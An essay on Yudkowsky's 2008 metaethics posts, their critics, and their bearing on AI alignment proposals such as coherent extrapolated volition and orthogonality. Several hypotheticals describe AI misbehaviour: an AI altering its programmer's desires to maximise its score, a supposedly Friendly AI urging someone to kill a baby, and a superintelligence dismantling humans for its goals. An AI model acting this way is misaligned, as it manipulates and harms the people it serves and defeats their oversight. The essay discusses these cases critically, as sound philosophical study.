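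If Bedke's dilemma is sound, non-naturalists face a worse problem than this. Suppose they got good evidence that torturing babies lacks the non-natural property they take badness to be. Becoming less sure that torturing babies is bad would be like caring less about someone's pain because of the wind on Mars. But they think that being bad and having this property are the same thing, so they can't rationally ignore the evidence.

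Chappell replies in the blog post *Ambiguously Normative Testimony* (2019) that everyone faces this puzzle, whatever their metaethics. He imagines a reliable Oracle who rolls a 100-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 99, she uses "F" to mean "bad", and if it lands on 100, she uses it to mean something else. She then lists everything that is F, and her list matches your own list of bad things except for one missing act. Chappell thinks you should sometimes change your mind about that act, depending on how sure you were. He would give up non-naturalism before he believed that torturing animals is okay, but he might let the Oracle persuade him on a question he already considered open.

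Suppose, for example, that "F" would cover exactly this list if she rolled 100. If you had been 60% sure that the missing act was bad, you should now be only about 1.5% sure. If you had been 99.99% sure, you should still be about 99% sure, and conclude that she almost certainly rolled 100. That may not satisfy Bedke, because your doubt has still grown from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred, and the missing act might be torturing babies.

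A 2023 reply to Bedke in *Philosophical Studies* concedes that even a small drop in confidence is a problem, and agrees with Chappell that non-naturalists aren't the only ones who face it. Anyone with a theory of what badness is could get evidence that torture doesn't fit the theory. The reply proposes treating some moral beliefs as more basic than any metaethical theory, so that evidence about the theory can't count against them. You could still change your mind about harming babies if you learned that they feel nothing, but no discovery about non-natural properties would change it.

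This gives realists a sensible response to Yudkowsky. Someone who reads "Pain Is Good" should conclude that the tablet isn't morality. But if *all* their moral beliefs are basic in this way, they could never learn from metaethics that nothing is right, which is the discovery Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine in his first post.

### Can you reject any conclusion you dislike?

Some readers noticed that Yudkowsky didn't usually let people dismiss a moral argument because they hated the conclusion. In 2007 he had asked on the same blog whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for 3^^^3 people to each get a dust speck in the eye. (3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s.) He thought the specks would be worse. If each speck is slightly bad and the badness adds up, enough specks must outweigh any torture.

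One commenter under *The Moral Void* called Yudkowsky's line about not listening "an incredibly dangerous argument", because you could use it to dismiss a moral argument for preferring the torture. Another complained that "shut up and multiply", Yudkowsky's slogan for trusting such sums over your feelings, was itself an off-switch that replaced morality with math.

Unlike "Pain Is Good", which doesn't follow from anything most people care about, the argument for torture starts from the harmless-looking thought that a speck in the eye is a little bad for whoever gets it. If you reject the conclusion, you have to say where the argument goes wrong. One reader did this by doubting that the badness adds up without limit. Suppose the badness of n specks were 10n/(n + 1,000,000). A million specks would then score 5, and no number of specks could reach 10, so a torture that scored 100 would always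 be worse. But after the first few billion specks, another one adds almost nothing to the total, even though it stings as much as the first.

So Yudkowsky can reject the tablet and accept the argument about the specks without contradicting himself. But a reader who says "I just don't care about specks in that way" is following his instruction to appeal to what they care about.

Some of Carlsmith's moral realist friends live by something like an unwelcome tablet. They accept the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, blissful one. His version replaces utopia with a zillion slightly happy lizards. He says, half-jokingly, that these friends admit the true morality could have been much nicer, and that they would immediately reject the lizard world if they stopped believing in moral facts. He asks why people who already deny moral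 facts shouldn't just say "whatever" to conclusions like this.

Sometimes people can't act on all their moral beliefs. Many think that it's wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it's fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any morally important way. These beliefs are inconsistent, so nobody can act on all three, however little they care about consistency.

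In other cases "whatever" is possible but may be expensive. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, you might pay for a series of swaps that leaves you where you started, with less money. Carlsmith used to think this was a strong reason to have systematic values, but he now finds it weak. Such swaps seem rare in real life, and making your preferences consistent would mean giving up one that may matter more to you than the money.

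The better reason, Carlsmith suggests in a second essay, is that moral theorising shows you what you are doing and lets you choose whether to go on. Someone eating pork chops might feel horror at a dog locked in a cramped crate and nothing for a pig in the same crate. If they look into it, they may find that they only care about the animals their culture values, and would have ignored the dog too had they grown up elsewhere. They don't have to change, but they can now decide whether they want to be like that. This partly answers the worry about psychopaths writing their own tablets, because it gives people a reason to examine their wishes before acting on them, though it won't move a psychopath who examines his wishes and likes them. Carlsmith concedes that anti-realists have a harder time explaining what it means to get ethics right.

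Michael Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* is more pessimistic. It considers theories like utilitarianism, which override many ordinary moral judgments for the sake of consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth. Realists can defend this because a simple theory that fits the facts is more likely to be true. Suppose ten kinds of act could each be wrong or permissible, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If the ten are unrelated, the chance of getting the actual combination is 1 in 1,024. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidate features, the chance is 1 in 20. The simple theory therefore gains a lot of support when it fits, even if it gets a few of our fallible judgments wrong. But this defence only makes sense if there are moral facts.

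Zhao rejects three other reasons to prefer simple theories. They aren't easier to use, since most people make everyday moral judgments effortlessly while utilitarians have to calculate consequences. A theory might seem fairer if it never treats two acts differently without a deeper explanation, but every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and most people are happy to treat killing as worse than letting die. Finally, someone might simply like simple theories, but it would be wrongfully self-assertive to condemn other people for not killing one to save five because of a taste they don't share. Zhao concludes that if there are no moral facts, moral philosophy may have to leave most of our judgments as they are.

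That would be a problem for anyone who rejects the tablet but still wants to persuade people to choose the torture. But Zhao uses "realism" unusually broadly, to include views on which moral claims are true because of something about human minds. A person could reject the tablet and still be a realist in this sense if they think moral truths are truths about what people care about.

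## How does the argument shape Yudkowsky's theory of morality and his plans for AI?

Yudkowsky explained the purpose of the two posts four weeks later, in *Changing Your Metaethics* (27 July 2008). He imagines a panel of theists, Platonists and followers of Ayn Rand who all agree that killing is wrong but disagree about why. Each insists that morality collapses if their own theory is false. Most of their theories must be false, but it's hard to give up a theory calmly if you think it's the only thing keeping you from murder.

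Yudkowsky offers them a "line of retreat". If your theory no longer requires you to save lives, you can drag the child off the tracks anyway, so you can find out whether the theory is true without fear. He adapts this from a familiar reply to believers who think morality needs God. Even if God gave you orders, you would decide whether to obey them, and you could be good without any orders. Yudkowsky points out that the reply still works if you replace "God" with "the trend of the universe", or even with "morality".

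The argument works only where you'd still have a motive, though. You'd very likely still want to save a child on the tracks, but the reader who expected to drop veganism and Fairtrade probably wouldn't have a motive to keep them up. One commenter also noted that people brought up as Christians may keep the morality when they lose the theory, but asked why their children should listen to them. The commenter suspected that religion gets some people to do the right thing for the wrong reasons, when they might otherwise not have done it at all. Yudkowsky's argument is about what one adult can do, and it doesn't address this.

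### What "should" stands for

Two days later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky gave his own theory of morality. He starts by observing that "should" spreads backwards from results to causes. If a child in the path of a train should live, then someone should flip the switch that stops the train, so they should pull the string that flips the switch, and so they should press the button that pulls the string.

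A simple machine for saving children could plan by searching in two directions. It searches forward from its possible actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two kinds of mark meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. Its builder might call the second mark "leads-to-child-living", but any nonsense word would work as well.

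Yudkowsky thinks that "should" is a mark of the second kind in human brains, traced back from many more things than one child's survival. Written out in full, the word would become an enormous question about whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. The question would also include the arguments that would change your mind if you heard them, so your present values only approximate it. People use it every day, though they can no more write it out than list their own neurons.

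To show that such a mark can be real without being a physical thing, Yudkowsky imagines a brain that automatically tags every group of objects with its remainder after division by 5. Seventeen objects would look "2-ish" to this brain, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. It would be a mistake to treat 2-ishness as an extra attribute of the objects, like an electric charge, but it would still be true that the remainder is 2 and false that it is 3. He thinks "that was wrong" can be true in the same way, although no instrument could detect wrongness.

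The comparison is good but limited. Everyone who divides 17 by 5 gets the same remainder, 2, but people worry that others may be answering a different moral question, as if they were dividing by 7.

### The man who would have obeyed

In *The Moral Void*, Yudkowsky seems to be arguing partly with his past self. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, from 18 July 2008, he says that in 1999 he thought he knew nothing about morality, and that it might require the extermination of the human species. If it did, he saw no virtue in resisting, since extinction would by definition be what "should" happen. He distrusted his own feelings because evolution had produced them, and was especially suspicious of anything that looked self-serving, such as the idea that human happiness is good. He expected a superintelligent AI to work out the right answer because it was superintelligent.

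He later decided that this position was inconsistent. If he really knew nothing about morality, he couldn't have ruled out that all of it was "do whatever Emperor Ming says". He did rule that out, so he must have known something. He also couldn't have known that any particular program, however clever, would output morality. He quotes his colleague Marcello Herreshoff, who said that we only bother to run a program when we don't know its output but do know an important fact about that output. Someone with no idea what "right" means wouldn't know any such fact about the output of a program meant to work out what is right.

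Yudkowsky therefore concludes that you have to start from what your own brain would recognise as a moral consideration. You can criticise any part of it later, but only by using the other parts. A commenter objected that this starting point is as arbitrary as a tablet with "Thou shalt murder" on it, since we find both rather than choosing them, and one just happens to be in our DNA. Yudkowsky could reply that we have nowhere else to begin. That is probably true, but it explains why we trust these intuitions without showing that they are right in any sense that would have satisfied him in 1999.

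### A pill that makes you want to kill

One reader of *The Moral Void* called its argument a restatement of ethical egoism, the view that you should do whatever serves your own interests. The reader objected that "Why should you even listen?" works just as well against a morality that tells you to save lives, and that under the argument, someone with terrible desires, such as a paedophile, could never learn that they were wrong.

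Yudkowsky's theory has an answer to this. Suppose somebody slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. If "right" meant "what I want", killing would become right as soon as the pill took effect. But in Yudkowsky's theory, "right" stands for a long sentence whose meaning doesn't depend on who is asking or when. Whether killing is right depends on whether anyone dies, so the answer is the same before and after the pill. Yudkowsky says you might well kill someone, but something other than morality would then be controlling what you did.

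Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, tried to summarize the theory by saying that "I should do X" means I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* by comparing two calculators. When you press 2, + and 3, the first calculates 2 + 3. The second calculates what it will display when you press those keys, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator, but we would be like the second if "right" meant "whatever I would decide".

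Ord then asked which question is fixed. Suppose Mary values only her own pleasure, but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments, and that "should" refers to what she would value after hearing them. She can legitimately change by learning a fact, but not by being drugged. But he admitted that people might reach different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order, and that choosing how to extrapolate is itself a moral judgment. When another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him using only true facts, he agreed, and added that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs. The computation is therefore less fixed than the pill example suggests, because the pill is an easy case that almost everyone would refuse.

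Other readers thought the theory was still relativism. One granted that there are facts about whether an act is good by the standards of a given person's computation, but objected that nothing makes one computation more correct than another, except by its own standards. Yudkowsky accepts most of this. He says that no argument would move every possible mind, and that a mind that only wanted to maximise the number of paperclips wouldn't respond to moral arguments. But he denies that everything is therefore permitted. In his example, three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, demands all of it. A fair share is still a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks.

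Critics with a background in philosophy complain more precisely that the theory treats some moral disagreements as differences in what people mean by "right". If you said "killing is right" after taking the pill, your word "right" would stand for a different long sentence, so your statement would be true. You and your former self wouldn't disagree about killing any more than two people disagree when one uses "bank" for a river's edge and the other for a place that keeps money. The same would be true of two people arguing about abortion if no fact or argument could ever bring them to agree. Most people would say that those two do disagree and that at least one of them is mistaken.

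Yudkowsky replies that such cases are rare because human brains are alike. When two people argue about what is right, he thinks, they are usually both guessing at what they would believe if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think. He offers this claim about human psychology as a reasonable hope. If it is false, the critics are right that his theory is a kind of relativism, though the theory would still imply that it is wrong for you to take the pill.

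### Nobody can rewrite the tablet

Yudkowsky returned to the stone tablet in December 2012, in *By Which It May Be Judged*. Atheists often use the Euthyphro dilemma to argue that goodness doesn't come from God, and Yudkowsky extends the argument to everything physical. He asks readers to imagine a world where slaughtering babies has become right because new words were chiselled into a great Stone Tablet of Morality. If they can't, he argues, then rightness doesn't depend on any tablet, or on the physical state of anything else. He concludes that "right" is a logical matter, like the fact that 2 times 3 is 6, which would remain true even if you ground the universe to powder and found no 6 in it.

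This seems to undercut his 2008 question, since it means he agrees with the commenter who thought it meaningless to suppose that morality could be different. In 2008 he also allowed for a tablet "in the structure of logic", which is roughly where he now puts morality.

But the two arguments can work together. The older question is addressed to people who think that morality comes from outside them, and their discomfort with a tablet that commands murder is evidence that they never really thought so. The 2012 essay draws that conclusion openly. It can't rule out an unpleasant surprise in the long sentence itself, though, because nobody has read it. In Yudkowsky's own example of moral progress, people who approved of slavery were wrong by standards they could be brought to see. Perhaps a million years of thought would lead you to something that you would now find monstrous. You would then have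 the same problem as with the tablet, except that the command would come from your own reasoning. Yudkowsky was planning to have an AI do this thinking for us.

### Who should build the AI?

Yudkowsky says in *The Meaning of Right* that he took up metaethics because he had to "make a physical system outside myself do what's right". That aim suggests why a candidate's answer to the job interview question about killing babies would matter. He never explained how he would have marked the answers, so what follows is inference. A candidate who ticks "yes" resembles Yudkowsky in 1999, and might build an AI to carry out the true morality without checking whether anyone would survive it. A candidate who ticks "no" would put something above what they believe to be right. That could be ordinary decency, which is reassuring, or their own preferences, which is alarming in someone with so much power.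 The best candidate might refuse to tick either box and ask how killing babies could be inherently right.

Building an AI to do what its programmer wants is less safe than it seems, because the AI could change those wants, as the pill does. In an example from *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the AI gets 20 points if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 Xs, and 60 points if the programmer strongly wants Y and there are 30 Ys. It gets nothing for supplying Ys to a programmer who wants X. If X is hard to get and Y is something easy to get, such as iron atoms, the AI scores highest by altering the programmer's brain to crave iron and then producing a lot of it.

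Yudkowsky thinks patches won't help. If you cap the score, the AI still has a reason to make the programmer want something it is sure it can supply. If you forbid it to change the programmer at all, it can't talk to them, because talking to people changes them. And if you forbid only certain methods, it will look for others. One commenter thought an easy fix was to define what people value by how they were before anyone switched the AI on. This removes the incentive to tamper with people, and it fits Yudkowsky's claim that the question is fixed. But it doesn't tell the AI how to use what people were like then to work out what they would want if they thought about it properly.

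That was the subject of his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose you want a diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. You have decided on box A, but in a sense you want box B, and Yudkowsky calls this your volition. Extrapolating it means working out what you would want if you knew more, thought faster and were more the person you wished you were. His proposed AI would do this for all of humanity and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The programmers wouldn't need to write down the long sentence, because the AI would learn it from the people who embody it. Yudkowsky also warns there that arguing about such goals is "easy, fun, and distracting", since a good goal is useless to a designer who can't make an AI pursue it.

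### An AI that finds nothing worth doing

Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, combined this proposal with the proof of nihilism in a comment on *What Would You Do Without Morality?*. In his scenario, you build an AI to extrapolate your own volition, but it puts on a pretty light show and then does nothing. You and other people who know the theory check the code and agree that it should have worked. You try again with completely different code, perhaps millions of times, sometimes extrapolating slightly different wishes in slightly different ways, but the result is always the same.

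Yudkowsky replied that he now had to redo the thought experiment, and added a detail. Each time, the AI has shut itself down with the message "desirability differentials vanished", meaning that once it had worked out what you would want if you were wiser, no outcome was better than any other. This is a sharper version of his own question about all utilities equalling zero. You still get hungry and would still save the child, but the person you are trying to become wouldn't care either way.

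First he would look at the code to find out what had happened. Assuming that this is against the rules, he had three other ideas:

- He could run simpler extrapolations until he found one in which some things were still desirable, and stop worrying about whatever had made the difference. If the trouble came from making people more like the people they wished they were, he would drop that ideal and revise his morality to match.
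- He could change himself into something with a coherent morality.
- He could carry on as before but care less about the far future, as though someone had told him that he had to die within a thousand years.

By proposing to go back to simpler extrapolations, Yudkowsky treats his own extrapolated volition as he treated the tablet. If it leaves nothing desirable, he relies on what he cares about now. That is consistent, but it weakens the claim that "right" refers to where all the arguments would lead. If he can drop an ideal for that reason, Mary might ask why she can't drop the arguments that would make her care about other people. He could reply that she would be rejecting an answer, whereas he has been given none, but he didn't say what he would do if the AI's answer were "Pain Is Good".

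### An AI you trust tells you to kill

The cryptographer Hal Finney came close to asking that in a comment on *The Moral Void*. Suppose you have built a superintelligent AI, you are convinced it is Friendly, and it tells you to kill a particular baby. Killing the baby will massively increase humanity's future happiness, and every alternative involves much more suffering. Someone has abandoned the baby, the death would be painless, and nobody would ever know. When you ask why it has to be you, the AI replies that there isn't much time and that you are amoral enough not to suffer much afterwards. Finney added that many readers of the blog seemed to fit this description.

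One reader, who called himself an amoralist, refused to do it without a complete explanation and suggested that Finney would have more success with "extremely moral utilitarians" than with amoralists. Another refused because nobody has the right to sacrifice the baby's life. A third would need to be very sure that the AI was both friendly and able to make such predictions, but later worried that demanding more certainty could become an excuse for doing nothing. A fourth asked why the AI didn't act itself, if necessary by controlling a human body for a few minutes. If this really happened, that reader would consider many other explanations before concluding that the AI was being honest.

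The suspicious reader gives the best practical advice. But Finney's case is harder than the tablet, because the AI gives a reason you already care about. You can't dismiss it by asking why you should listen, as you can with the tablet. If the AI really has worked out what you would want after hearing every argument, then on Yudkowsky's theory it is a better guide to what is right than your own horror is.

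In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers leaving even more to the AI. Instead of telling it to extrapolate our wishes, we could tell it to do what is morally right and let it work out what that is. We wouldn't have to decide whose wishes count or how much they need to agree. The AI might also avoid moral mistakes that all of us share. But Bostrom warns that what is right could be terrible for us. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, the AI might take us apart and use our atoms for something that feels more pleasure than we do. He suggests a compromise in which the AI does whatever our extrapolated volition prefers among morally permissible acts. He also suggests that an AI that finds no suitable moral truths could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

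This proposal is an engineering version of Yudkowsky's tablet. Bostrom even describes what many of us would like to write on the tablet. We might let the AI turn nearly all of the accessible universe into pleasure and keep the Milky Way for ourselves.

### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligent AI would discover what is right and act accordingly. Some people still hope so. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will end up with the same values. An AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

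Yudkowsky now accepts that a superintelligence could discover what is moral, but rejects the idea that it would therefore act morally. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that only wants to make tiny titanium cubes. It would probably be much better than humans at working out which act is the most moral, and could "ace a written exam on ethics", but it would choose whichever act led to the most cubes. The page compares this to humour. The machine could predict exactly which jokes you would find funny, but you couldn't make it laugh by finding a good enough joke.

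There is also little reason to expect such a machine to change its goal once it understood ours. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, so given what he wants now, losing that desire would be a bad idea. For the same reason, Dung expects a superintelligence to keep a harmful goal no matter how good its moral judgment is. He also rejects the argument that objective moral facts would save us, which relies on the claim that anyone who judges an act wrong must feel some motivation not to do it.

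*Against Coercion* avoids part of this objection by assuming that the AI is a moral agent, but the cube-maker isn't one. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine a morality that they could read but had no reason to follow. Our morality would be like that for the cube-maker.
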